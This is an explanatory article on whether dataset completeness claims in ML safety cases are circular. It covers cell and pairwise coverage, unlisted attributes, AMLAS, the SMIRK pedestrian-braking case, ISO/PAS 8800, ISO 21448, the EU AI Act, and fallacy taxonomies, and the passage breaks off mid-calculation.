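# Dataset completeness relative to an attribute list: is the safety argument circular?

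## What does it mean to call a dataset complete relative to a list?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and cars write safety cases for a regulator or independent assessor to read before the system goes into service. If the system learned its behaviour from data, the argument must include a claim about the data, often that the dataset is complete. In practice, engineers mean that it is complete relative to a list. They list the hazards, conditions or scene properties they think relevant, then show that the dataset contains enough examples of each. Critics call this argument circular, on the grounds that the list comes from the same knowledge that shaped the data, so a factor nobody thought of is missing from both.

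### Why the data need an argument

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and a reviewer can check the code against the requirements. In machine learning, developers supply examples of inputs and outputs, and a machine generates the algorithm from them, as Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) describe in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*. For example, developers use thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, conclude that the data encode the requirements for the model, so any argument for its safety must address the data explicitly. A gap in the dataset is therefore a gap in the specification. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a dataset without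 night images for a car that is supposed to drive at night.

A safety argument of this kind starts from hazards, the states or conditions of a system that can lead to harm. For an automatic emergency brake, the obvious hazard is that the car fails to brake for a person in its path. Engineers then work back to the possible causes of that failure. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, by Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch, mentions blur, occlusion and bad exposure as hazards for a camera.

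Nobody can argue that a system is safe everywhere, so engineers also define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions (such as roads, weather, light and traffic) under which they design the system to work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian-detecting emergency brake, ties its data requirements to the ODD. Heavy snowfall is outside the ODD, so the training images don't need to show any. The requirements also call for exactly one pedestrian in every image that contains pedestrians, so a dataset can meet them all without any pictures of crowds.

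To compare a dataset with an ODD, engineers describe both using the same attributes. An attribute is a named property of a sample, such as weather, with a set of possible values, such as rain and fog. The attribute list is the set of attributes they choose for the comparison.

### Counting cells

Take a camera-based detector that has to find pedestrians in front of a car. Its engineers settle on four attributes.

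| Attribute | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night | 3 |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
| Distance | near, middle, far | 3 |
| Posture | standing, walking, running | 3 |

A cell is one combination of values, one for each attribute: a walking person, far away, at night, in fog. The number of cells is the product of the numbers of values, here 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108. Coverage is then a simple fraction:

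coverage = (cells with enough samples) / (all cells on the list)

There are two reasons to count combinations as well as single values. First, the detector might handle night and fog separately but fail when they occur together. Second, a dataset can contain every value but combine them in too few ways. Ashmore and colleagues describe animal pictures in which the type of animal goes with a particular background, and they call such a dataset incomplete.

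The number of samples each combination needs is a separate decision. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, treat this threshold as an input that somebody must justify statistically, and cite a rule of thumb of around 30 per combination. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, study an aircraft collision-avoidance system and count a cell as covered once it contains a single test scenario. They consider this coverage necessary for safety but not sufficient, because it shows that the developers have tested the model in that cell, not that the model behaves correctly there.

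With the threshold at 30, the pedestrian team needs at least 3,240 images, 30 for each of the 108 cells. If they collect these, coverage is 108/108, or 100 percent, and they may claim relative completeness, meaning that the dataset covers everything on the stated list.

Completeness is a different property from representativeness, which concerns proportions. In the team's dataset, snow is as common as clear weather, which is true of few roads. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report that their simulated data filled 89.65 percent of the intervals into which they had divided relative altitude. The parameter still failed their test of fit with the target distribution because the data bunched so heavily around small altitude differences. They concede that the failure was partly due to the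 target, a broad curve that they had assumed. The European aviation regulator, EASA, expects applicants to show both completeness and representativeness.

### Why engineers settle for pairs

The number of cells is the product of the number of values each attribute can take, so it grows quickly as attributes are added. Gladisch and colleagues modelled a scene in which a child crosses the road at an intersection. Their model, which they call simple, has ten attributes, most with only two values, and 11,520 cells. Ruling out wet streets that look dry removed 2,304 cells and left 9,216.

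The usual way to require fewer combinations is to ask only for all pairs of values. Pairwise coverage is the share of all possible pairs, across every two attributes, that occur somewhere in the dataset. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) gives a general formula for any number t of attributes, which divides the number of combinations of t values that appear in the data by the number of valid combinations of t values. Pairwise coverage is the case t = 2. In the pedestrian example, the six pairs of attributes give 12 + 9 + 9 + 12 + 12 + 9 = 63 pairs of values.

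Each image shows six pairs at once, so a few images can cover many pairs. Weather and distance alone make 12 pairs, so the team needs at least 12 images, and 12 well-chosen ones cover all 63 pairs. At 30 samples for each pair, that comes to 360 images instead of 3,240. The saving grows with the size of the model. Gladisch and colleagues needed 21 test cases to cover the 321 pairs in theirs. When they drew test cases at random to imitate untargeted collection on the road, 21 cases missed about 28 pairs, and it typically took 100 to cover them all.

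The justification comes from software testing. In studies between 1999 and 2004, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that one or two parameters cause most software failures, that progressively fewer failures involve three or more, and that nearly all involve at most six, as NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recounts. If that holds for the detector, a dataset with every pair could reveal most of its faults. But those studies looked at written programs. Cody and colleagues note that a learned model's faults need not be reproducible, so one test of a combination may not be enough.

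The 12 chosen combinations leave 96 of the 108 cells empty. Although pairwise coverage is 100 percent, the data may well include people at night in fog, distant people at night, and distant people in fog, but no distant person at night in fog. Even setting aside whether the list is right, a claim that a dataset is complete must therefore specify both the list and the size of the combinations covered.

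### An attribute nobody listed

Suppose the team did not think to include what the person is pushing or carrying. Adding this attribute with four values (nothing, a bicycle, a pram, a large box) gives a longer list with 108 × 4 = 432 cells. If everybody in the team's images is empty-handed, the images fill 108 of the 432 cells, and coverage of the longer list is 25 percent. The same images still fill every cell of the original list, so the report of 100 percent coverage for that list is still correct.

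Pairwise coverage falls less, to 66 percent. The new attribute adds 52 pairs (4 × 13, since the other four attributes have 13 values between them), for a total of 115, of which the data contain 76. A second overlooked attribute with four values, only one of them in the data, would reduce coverage by cells to 6.25 percent. Collecting more images to the same plan, even ten times as many, would not change any of these figures.

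In this example, what the person carries is an unlisted factor, a property of the environment that affects safety but is not on the list. The data also lack it, for the same reason, so it is a shared blind spot.

A list can be too short in two ways. If it lacks a value, whoever labels the images has a chance of noticing, because an image of a person lying in the road, for example, fits none of the three postures. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures, due to de Gelder and colleagues, that can register this kind of gap. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded driving data cover, and the second is how much of the data the catalogue of scenario categories covers. An image that fits no category lowers the second measure. If the list lacks a whole attribute, however, every image still fits a cell. A woman pushing a pram on a clear day, near the car and walking, goes into the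 cell for clear day, near and walking, and both measures stay at 100 percent.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "Novelty" for such samples, which lie inside an ODD according to the parameters that describe it but would lie outside if the description included at least one more parameter. The paper contrasts these with data that fall outside the ODD and look like errors only because a parameter is missing. Its worked example is closer to this second kind. A designer caps take-off speed at Mach 0.4, and heavy cargo aircraft, which can often exceed that, turn up in service outside the specified region, where engineers can at least see them.

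In an experiment on handwritten digits, Cody and colleagues found a gap that they could not see from their list of factors. They trained a network on upright digits only, and its accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.17 when they tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They first described each image by its digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, and its average darkness, which hardly change when a digit turns. With only these three factors on the list, coverage did not correlate with error. They then added a fourth factor, taken from a second network that compresses images and whose output does shift with rotation. Now the share of value pairs from the upright digits that were absent from the rotated ones rose steadily from 0 to 0.28 as accuracy fell. The experiment used only one small image set and seven angles, but it is a clear example of coverage being uninformative about failures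 until the researchers added the factor on which the failures depended. They knew which factor to look for because they had rotated the images themselves.

### Why the claim stays relative

The obvious response is to write a longer list, which can work in some systems. The network in the collision-avoidance study of Stefani and colleagues receives five numbers: relative altitude, the vertical rates of the two aircraft, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. A list of those five covers everything the network receives, except differences smaller than the intervals into which the engineers divided each number. The full list makes 55,296,000 cells, but Stefani and colleagues shortened it. They merged the nine values of the previous advisory into one, and did the same with the 32 intervals of the intruder's vertical rate, because their scenarios held that rate fixed. That left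 192,000 cells, of which their 1.97 million rows of data reached 6,455, or 3.36 percent. With the intruder's rate back on the list, the figure drops to about 0.1 percent (6,455 of 6,144,000). As in the pedestrian example, the list is missing an attribute, but Stefani and colleagues knew about it and declared it.

Engineers have no such starting point for a camera looking at a street. In principle they could list every input, because there are finitely many images. But for greyscale pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 shades, the number of possible images has nearly 158,000 digits, and almost all of those images are noise. So engineers describe the scene instead of the pixels, and a list of scene attributes has no natural end. After what the person carries, they could add clothing, reflections, the vehicle parked behind, or the hand of a second person at the edge of the frame. Ten more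 attributes with three values each would raise the 108 cells to about 6.4 million, and at 30 images a cell the team would need some 191 million images.

New kinds of road user can also appear while people are writing the list. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives the example of electric scooters, which nobody had foreseen and which many detection datasets lack. A detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian, so the new kind of road user falls into an existing class, much as the pram falls into an existing cell.

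Finite lists also fail for a more general reason. Any such list sorts situations into finitely many cells, and the situations within a cell still differ in endless ways. Thirty images represent the whole cell only if none of those differences matters to the detector. An unlisted factor that affects the detector can make this assumption false, and no count of cells can support it, because the count treats all the situations in a cell as the same. Absolute completeness, the claim that a dataset covers everything in the operating environment that matters for safety, listed or not, would require the assumption to hold in every cell. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues listed measuring completeness across the operational domain as an open challenge. In 2026, Stefani and colleagues wrote that existing aviation guidance still does not specify how to quantify it.

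An assessor can check relative completeness. Two people with the same list, labels and threshold will get the same number, and if it is below 100 percent they will also get a list of the empty cells, which shows developers what to collect next. This advantage explains why engineers make the claim. But the calculation takes the choice of attributes as given, so it cannot confirm that the list is exhaustive. Asudeh and colleagues leave that choice to a human expert with knowledge of the domain. Kaakai and colleagues define the operational domain, from which the operational design domain (ODD) derives, as a specification of "all foreseeable operating conditions", which makes it depend on what somebody was able to foresee. Mattioli and colleagues go further and say that mapping the ODD onto a dataset specification yields an "exhaustive list of attributes", though they also grant that the complexity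 of an environment is often hard to reduce to a clear input domain.

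## What do standards and published safety cases ask of the list itself?

Counting cells cannot show that the right attributes are on the list, so another part of the safety case has to support the list. AMLAS, a method for building safety cases around learned components, gives the most detailed account of where that support comes from. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. AMLAS is guidance, not a standard, but the SMIRK project followed it step by step for its pedestrian-braking system, and a SMIRK author later wrote the British Standards Institution's worked example for the ISO document on AI in cars.

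### AMLAS: two claims about the data

AMLAS has six stages, each ending with a template argument for engineers to fill in. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system, work out what the learned component must do to control them, and turn this into requirements on the model. Some requirements concern performance, such as a minimum accuracy. Others concern robustness, and for these the engineers must name the ways in which inputs can vary while the model still performs. Hawkins and colleagues call these the dimensions of variation. They are in effect an attribute list, and engineers define them before anyone collects data for the model.

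The engineers write data requirements only after that, under four criteria. Relevance means that the data match the intended setting, so pictures for a car come from a camera mounted where the car's own camera will be. Accuracy mostly concerns labels, such as which point counts as the position of a half-hidden pedestrian. Balance concerns how samples are distributed. The guidance cites a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came mostly (93.6 percent) from male patients. Completeness is the extent to which the data cover "a set of measurable dimensions of the operating domain".

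The guidance uses lighting as its example of completeness. A car has to work at all times of day and cope with changing light levels, so the data requirement calls for samples from all times of day and under four conditions: sunlight, cloud, rural roads with headlights, and urban street lighting. A dataset with plenty of each meets the requirement. The four conditions don't include tunnels or glare from oncoming headlights. Images of a low sun shining straight into the lens would count as sunlight, but the requirement doesn't call for them. Checking the data against the requirement, however carefully, would not reveal that any of these were missing.

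A second example in the guidance shows that a requirement can be wrong even when no attribute is missing. The model predicts life expectancy for patients with liver failure, using a score that combines four laboratory tests. The guidance notes that the normal ranges of these tests are known, and its sample requirement asks for patients with bilirubin levels across the range 5.13 to 32.49. In the usual units, that is roughly the range for healthy adults, and a failing liver commonly pushes bilirubin far above it. Hawkins and colleagues do say "as a minimum", and any liver specialist would object, but a dataset could still meet the requirement without including a single patient of the kind the model is for.

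The template argument for the data has a place for both kinds of mistake. Its top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient, and two claims support it:

- The *sufficiency claim* is that the data requirements are good enough to make it possible to build a model that meets its safety requirements.
- The *conformity claim* is that the data meet the data requirements.

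Engineers gather plenty of evidence for conformity by validating each dataset against each of the four criteria and logging how they collected, processed and augmented the data. The only evidence for sufficiency is the data requirements justification report. Hawkins and colleagues say this report will typically need an analysis of whether the data requirements preserve the intent of the safety requirements, which may involve expert review and statistical analysis.

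The circularity objection doesn't apply to the conformity claim, because an assessor can check the data against the four light conditions by counting pictures. If tunnels matter and nobody thought of them, the data still conform, but the requirements are inadequate. The objection therefore applies only to the sufficiency claim, which has less evidence.

The error behind a missing factor may lie above the sufficiency claim. Read strictly, that claim compares the data requirements with the safety requirements on the model, and both draw on the same dimensions of variation. If those dimensions omit tunnels, the data can be sufficient for building a model that meets its requirements, because those requirements omit tunnels too. The error is then in the claim that the model's requirements are a valid development of the component's requirements. The two usual ways to support that claim in AMLAS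 are review by domain experts and simulation of a system that obeys the requirements. AMLAS also assumes that the component's safety requirements are correct, and leaves that to the safety case for the overall system. A factor can be left out at any of these levels, and each level below will then omit it too. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, writing that in an open environment a credible set of concrete requirements is very hard to formalise, "let alone complete".

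AMLAS requires engineers to explain gaps in the data's coverage of the list. In another example, a classifier sorts road signs into 43 types. The engineers vary the time of day (seven values), the weather (seven) and how much of the sign is hidden (eight), which gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 cells. A systematic check might find that no picture shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. According to the guidance, a full set is out of reach for most practical systems, so engineers should report the empty cells and explain why they do not undermine the system's safety, which they can do only for cells they have defined.

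### One task, two lists

The same six authors went further in a journal version of the method, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). In their example, a car has to detect stop signs and other road signs. They list six features of the environment and say that the safety argument will need to justify that this set is sufficient for the environment the car will meet. The features come from an analysis of the operating domain and from conditions "known, or expected, to impact component performance", and domain experts help to set the limits of each feature.

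Their example is again about road signs, so we can compare it with the list of 2021.

| | List of 2021 | List of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | light, heavy | low, medium, high |
| Fog | light, heavy | low, medium, high |
| Snow | light, heavy | not listed |
| Daylight | seven times of day | normal, bright, dark |
| Glare | not listed | three angles |
| Part of the sign hidden | up to 70% | up to 50% |
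| Damage to the sign | not listed | minor, severe |

A dataset with no damaged signs could pass a completeness check against the 2021 list, and one with no snow could pass a check against the 2025 list. The lists also differ in structure. In 2021 weather was one attribute, so a picture could be labelled rain or fog but not both. In 2025 rain and fog were separate attributes, so a complete dataset also had to include pictures with both. Both lists are illustrations, and neither was presented as finished, so comparing them is weak evidence of how many factors working engineers forget. But the same people wrote both lists for much the same task, both are reasonable, and a completeness claim based on either would look equally sound.

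Paterson and colleagues say that they can derive appropriate behaviour for the system only where the description of the ODD is complete, and that assuring the completeness of the ODD "is a subject of ongoing research". They also suggest that each piece of context, including the description of the environment, may need its own argument that it can be trusted. They leave these arguments out of their diagrams to keep the diagrams readable, so an engineer who follows the method has no worked example of a good justification for a list.

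### SMIRK: a list taken from a catalogue

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows how engineers fill in the template in a finished safety case. It was written by a group of Swedish researchers and engineering companies, who believe it is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than the method's creators. They produced all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes and kept the ODD as small as they could: a single-lane rural road in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian moving at constant speed.

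All the data came from a simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. The team wrote scripts that placed a figure on or beside a road, varied its speed, angle and distance, and saved pictures from a virtual camera. Eight figures appeared in 616 scenarios each, 4,928 in all, and five geometric shapes appeared in another 100 as non-pedestrian examples.

SMIRK's data requirements largely follow an earlier paper on pedestrian detection at crossings, co-written by two of the creators of AMLAS. The SMIRK team replaced that paper's word "sufficient" with more specific wording and added requirements on walking pace and viewing angle. Seven of the requirements concern completeness, and one of these calls for images of all types of pedestrians "according to the demographics of the ODD". To identify those demographics, the team says it analysed the simulator's object catalogue instead of observing traffic or consulting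 accident statistics. The catalogue contains men and women in three styles of dress, a boy, and a male road worker, but no girls or female road workers.

The list of pedestrian types and the pictures of pedestrians come from the same catalogue. This is a clear case of the circularity that critics describe. The requirement could hardly fail, because any type missing from the catalogue is also missing from the requirement. The circularity does no harm here because SMIRK runs only in the simulator, and the team warns that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Nothing appears in the simulated scenes unless the team adds it, so the catalogue includes every type of pedestrian SMIRK can meet, and relative and absolute completeness coincide for pedestrian types. They would differ on a real road, where SMIRK could meet people the catalogue lacks, such as a girl or a person pushing a pram.

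To check the balance of their data, the team compared its shares of men, women and children with Swedish figures on pedestrian accidents. Men made up 50 percent of the data, for example, against 57 percent of deaths. Such statistics can show that the proportions are off, but only for the categories they cover, which here were age and sex.

The evidence for the sufficiency claim is a Fagan inspection, a formal procedure in which reviewers individually read a document, each from an assigned perspective, then meet to compare findings, and later confirm that the authors have fixed the problems. The team inspected the system requirements and the data specification separately, and the inspection of the data specification serves as the justification report that AMLAS calls for. The reviewers were competent, since all of them worked in automotive research and development, but they were hardly outsiders.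 They came from the organisations that co-wrote the paper and had taken part in the hazard analysis from which the requirements came.

While inspecting the system requirements, the reviewers added two robustness requirements to the list, that the detector must recognise pedestrians whatever their size and whatever their appearance. The size requirement proved useful. When the team tested the model on pictures not used in training, with about 67,600 of each pedestrian, the detector missed the adult woman 74 times, the adult man 54 times and the child 4,126 times. Nearly all of the misses of the child were at distances beyond 80 metres, where SMIRK's requirements no longer apply, and the team recorded the weakness for later designers.

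The requirement about appearance had less effect because the data specification reduced the open-ended phrase "irrespective of their appearance" to eight figures. Training used only three of them: a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual and a man in a business suit. The team reserved the other five for testing. The dataset as a whole therefore contains every type on the list, as the completeness requirement specifies, even though the model did not train on most of them.

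SMIRK has a second network that rejects pictures unlike the training data, to stop the car from braking for pedestrians who aren't there. With this filter switched on, misses of the adult woman rose from 74 to 87. Misses of the adult man, who in this test set was the construction worker, rose from 54 to 2,600, or from 0.08 to 3.8 percent. The detector had recognised him, but the filter rejected the detection, most likely because none of the training figures wore anything like his work clothes. The overall result still met the limit of 7 percent on misses within 50 metres. The team could see the effect because the construction worker was on the list and they had kept pictures of him for testing. The filter might well also reject a pedestrian whom nobody listed, and no test would show it.

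The SMIRK safety case also contains a traceability matrix, a table whose rows are the 12 requirements on the model and whose columns are 19 data requirements. Engineers use such tables to find requirements that no data support. Two rows have no links, one on misses over consecutive frames and one on processing speed, and the safety case marks both as unrelated to the data. The appearance requirement has several links. A link means only that a data requirement addresses the model requirement "at least partly", so the matrix doesn't reveal that "appearance" has been reduced to eight figures. It also can't reveal an unlisted factor, because that factor has no row or column.

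### ISO/PAS 8800 and the refinement of the input space

For production cars, the corresponding document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that comes before a full standard, and ISO published the first edition in December 2024. It has a clause on refining the definition of the input space, another on the safety analysis of datasets, and a chapter on assurance arguments.

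Hawkins (2025), a member of the British counterpart to the ISO committee, restates many of ISO/PAS 8800's requirements in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Developers must identify which properties of the data affect safety. They must also analyse the dataset for possible insufficiencies, find the root causes, and determine whether these could lead to a violation of the safety requirements. Each dataset requirement must trace to a safety requirement.

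The document sets a looser requirement for the list. Developers must refine the definition of the input space "to the degree suitable for initiating the AI safety lifecycle". The list therefore has to be good enough to start the lifecycle, and developers can add to it as they learn more from design, testing and safety analysis. They must also justify that the refined safety requirements are reasonable, and report any part of the input space in which the system fails to meet them.

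The AMLAS report argues that the requirements are sufficient, whereas an analysis of insufficiencies has people look for what is wrong with the data. This could help, because people who start from a possible accident and ask what in the data could cause it might think of a pram that nobody had listed. But analysts judge insufficiencies by whether they could violate the safety requirements, and those requirements take their scope from the input space definition, so analysts are not required to look outside that definition.

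The worked example follows the journal version of AMLAS and uses the same six features. Hawkins takes the overall structure of the ODD from ISO 34503, a standard taxonomy of driving conditions, and says that he has simplified the list. One data requirement asks for samples of each "viable combination" of the features. The six features make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 pictures of 43 types of sign, or about 30 per combination if they were spread evenly, which they won't be. But Hawkins also says that completeness means having the features present for all classes. Counting the combinations separately for each type of sign gives 74,304 cells, more than there are pictures, even before he sets a fifth of them aside for testing. Whether the dataset can meet the requirement therefore depends largely on which combinations count as viable, and the example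 does not say who decides that, or how.

Hawkins reports that a check on the distribution of each feature showed too few pictures with heavy rain. The remedy was synthetic pictures, with fog from simple mathematical models and glare and rain from generative AI. This is a sensible way to fill a known gap, but it can't help with a factor missing from the list, such as snow, because nobody would know to generate pictures of it.

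### ISO 21448 and the scenarios nobody knows

ISO 21448 deals with the harm a car can do when nothing in it is broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the system behaves hazardously in them and whether the developers know about them. The troublesome area contains the hazardous scenarios that the developers don't know about.

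The SMIRK team describes the procedure from a draft of the standard. Developers analyse the known hazards and the conditions that trigger them, and change the design where the risk is unreasonable. They then verify that the system copes with the known hazardous scenarios. During validation, they search for unknown hazardous scenarios and add any they find to the known ones. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to encounter an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour, and accept the remaining risk if it is small enough to meet acceptance criteria that depend on harm.

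Of the documents in this section, ISO 21448 deals most directly with the objection. Under it, developers assume that the list is incomplete and estimate how much risk lies outside it, whereas under AMLAS they justify the list. However, the ISO 21448 estimate concerns the system's behaviour, and the standard sets no test for whether a dataset is complete. Developers make the estimate themselves, and its quality depends on where they explore. SMIRK shows how exploration can stay inside the list. The team repeated its test scenarios with small random variations, and the car behaved correctly in all of them. But because the team had already defined the scenarios, the variations could reveal a distance or speed at which the car failed, but not a new kind of object.

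### Aircraft and the EU's AI Act

Aviation adds a step that lets an assessor check part of the sufficiency claim. The ODD of the learned component derives from the operational domain of the aircraft system, so the assessor can compare the two documents. If the operational domain includes icing and the ODD has no parameter for it, the applicant must explain the difference to EASA. The comparison cannot reveal a condition that nobody foresaw, because such a condition is absent from both documents.

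Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, unlike the York and ISO documents, is law. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must use training, validation and testing data that is, to the best extent possible, "complete in view of the intended purpose". The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers must also look for gaps in the data and consider how to address them.

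This is also a claim of relative completeness, but relative to a purpose instead of a list. The purpose "detect pedestrians in front of a car" neither mentions nor excludes prams, so a provider whose data lack prams cannot defend the gap just by saying that prams were not on the list. In that respect the legal wording is stricter than any count of cells. But someone must still turn the purpose into attributes before anyone can check a dataset, and the provider both states the purpose and chooses the attributes. The Act gives providers some headings to take into account: the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system.

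Cars and aircraft are largely outside Article 10 because the Act leaves them to sector legislation. For other systems, the duty does not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved its start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For most stand-alone systems, the provider will carry out the conformity assessment itself.

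## Is the argument circular, and in what sense?

A critic might call the completeness argument circular for three reasons. First, the conclusion may already be among the premises, in which case the argument proves nothing. Whether it is depends on how engineers word the claim. Second, the list needs its own completeness argument, which needs another in turn, but this problem affects every safety case. Third, the same people wrote the list and planned the data from the same knowledge, so checking one against the other reveals little. This third problem is the most serious, because careful wording doesn't remove it.

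### Is the conclusion among the premises?

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, sorts 33 fallacies into eight groups, one of which is circular reasoning. A writer can reason circularly in two ways, by restating the claim as a premise or by defining a key term so that the claim becomes trivially true.

The argument of the pedestrian team with its 108 cells runs like this:

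1. The list has 108 cells.
2. The dataset has at least 30 images for every cell.
3. Therefore the dataset is complete relative to the list.

This argument is not circular, because step 2 reports a count that could have come out differently and that anyone who doubts the conclusion can repeat. The conclusion adds very little to step 2, but that alone is not a flaw. An old worry, going back to John Stuart Mill, is that every valid argument is circular because its premises already guarantee its conclusion. In *Is Validity Circular?*, Fulmer (2024) finds a real puzzle behind this worry, since the definitions of a valid argument and a circular one are hard to keep apart. For a safety case, it is enough to use a rougher test and ask whether a person who doubts the conclusion would have the same reason to doubt one of the premises.

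Even a relative claim can fail this test if the engineers take the attribute list from the data. If the team had collected its images first and then listed the attributes and values it saw in them, every value on the list would be in the data by construction, and coverage of single values would always be 100 percent. This is the circular definition in the taxonomy. SMIRK's requirement on pedestrian types came close to it, because the requirement was drawn from the same simulator catalogue as the images.

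An argument for absolute completeness needs a different second step:

1. The dataset covers the list.
2. The list includes everything in the operating environment that matters for safety.
3. Therefore the dataset covers everything that matters for safety.

This argument is also valid, but counting images supports only step 1, and the critic doubts only step 2. Engineers who give no separate reason for step 2 have assumed the disputed part of their conclusion. If they defend step 2 by pointing out that every image fits a cell on the list, they are justifying the data by the list and the list by the data, which is circular in the plainest sense. The defence also fails because the woman with the pram fits a cell too.

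Few engineers would write step 2 down. It is more likely to enter the argument unnoticed, through an ambiguity in the word "complete". This would be equivocation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as an argument in which a term occurs at least twice and changes its meaning in between. Mattioli and colleagues use completeness in both senses in their paper. In a passage on data quality, they cite a classification that groups completeness with relevance, as the capability of representing "all and only the relevant aspects of the reality of interest". In their section on specifying datasets, completeness is something that engineers achieve by sampling along the listed attributes. They don't argue from one sense to the other, but a safety case could easily do so. An engineer shows that the data are complete relative to the list, a colleague writing a higher-level claim shortens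 this to "the data are complete", and the assessor reads that as a statement about the road.

Reviewers may not catch the change. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) points out that safety-argument reviews are manual and need expensive expertise. Greenwell and colleagues had two people independently look for fallacies in three real safety cases, on aircraft separation, a radioactive waste store and European air traffic management. In the aircraft separation case, one reviewer flagged 15 fallacies and the other 18, with only four in common. Much of the gap arose because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring error. But each also flagged two cases of ambiguous or misleading language, with none in common.

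Neither reviewer recorded a circular argument in any of the three safety cases, but they found at least one omission of key evidence in each. The sample is small, and the reviewers read only the diagrams for two of the cases, but the result suggests that literal circularity is not the most common flaw. A critic of completeness claims might do better to use the taxonomy's entry for "arguing from ignorance". The example given there is a safety case in which all credible hazards are said to have been identified because there is no evidence of any others. Engineers commit the same fallacy if they call an attribute list complete because nobody has suggested another attribute. The taxonomy includes an exception for cases where the writer can cite a sufficiently exhaustive search that found nothing, so engineers can avoid the fallacy by searching for missing attributes and describing the search.

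### Does the list need a list of its own?

Suppose the pedestrian team accepts that it must justify its attribute list. It compares the list with a published taxonomy of driving conditions, adds what was missing, and reports that the list now agrees with the taxonomy. The critic then asks why anyone should think the taxonomy is complete. The team can cite the committee of experts who wrote it, and the critic can ask the same about the committee's knowledge. This chain of justifications can go on forever, return to a claim the team has already made, or stop at something the team simply assumes.

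In practice the regress has to stop somewhere, as it does in every safety case. An engineer who certifies a bridge relies on a list of loads that no one has proved complete, so the regress is no more an objection to datasets than to bridges. Engineers must still say where they stopped and why they thought it reasonable to stop there. It also matters whether each step adds new information. Agreement between the taxonomy and the team's list is some evidence of completeness if people with different experience wrote the taxonomy, but not if the team copied its list from the taxonomy, because then the two were bound to agree.

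Database researchers have an exact version of this problem. Fan and Geerts (2010), in *Relative Information Completeness*, ask when a company can trust the answer to a question put to a database from which records may be missing. They assume that the company also keeps master data, a reference collection that everyone treats as closed, meaning that anything absent from it does not exist. Constraints tie part of the working database to the master data, and the rest of it is open. The database D is complete for a question Q if, for every larger database D′ that still obeys the constraints,

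Q(D′) = Q(D)

In words, no record that could still turn up would change the answer.

Their example is a company with a closed list of its domestic customers and an open table that shows which employee supports which customer. Someone asks which New Jersey customers with area code 908 one employee supports. If the answer includes every such customer on the closed list, it is complete, however many other records are missing. If the question covers all the employee's customers, including those abroad, nobody can tell whether the answer is complete, because the company has no closed list of foreign customers.

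A rule that limits the number of records can also establish completeness, without a closed list. If the rule is that an employee supports at most ten customers and the table shows ten, the answer is complete. If it shows seven, at most three are missing. But someone has to know that the rule is true, so completeness still depends on a limit from outside the data. Fan and Geerts prove that even with such limits, no algorithm can always decide whether a database is complete for questions in full first-order logic.

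The attribute list serves as the master data. Treating it as closed is sometimes reasonable, as with the five inputs of the aircraft collision-avoidance network, but nobody has a closed list for a street. Whether the detector will ever miss a pedestrian is an open-world question, like the one about all the customers.

Fan and Geerts also show how to diagnose the shortage. For a question about all customers, foreign and domestic, they find that no database could be complete relative to the existing master data, so the company must enlarge that data. Such a signal would be very useful for attribute lists. It works in their example because the customer table has a country column, so the company already knows that foreign customers exist, but the pedestrian team's table has no column for prams.

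### When the list and the data share an origin

Neither wording the claim as relative nor stopping the regress at a sensible place helps with the complaint about shared knowledge. Mattioli and colleagues describe how the sharing arises in ordinary engineering. The ODD usually drives data collection, and the attributes that describe each sample can come from the system requirements, where engineers specify the ODD. If the ODD omits a factor, the people collecting images aren't told to look for it, and the people writing the list have no reason to include it.

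The loss depends on how often the list and the data omit the same factors. Suppose each omits any given safety-relevant factor with probability 0.1. If the omissions are independent, both omit it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With probability 0.09, the data omit the factor but the list includes it, so the team finds an empty cell. Checking the data against the list therefore exposes 0.09/0.1, or 90 percent, of the factors the data omit.

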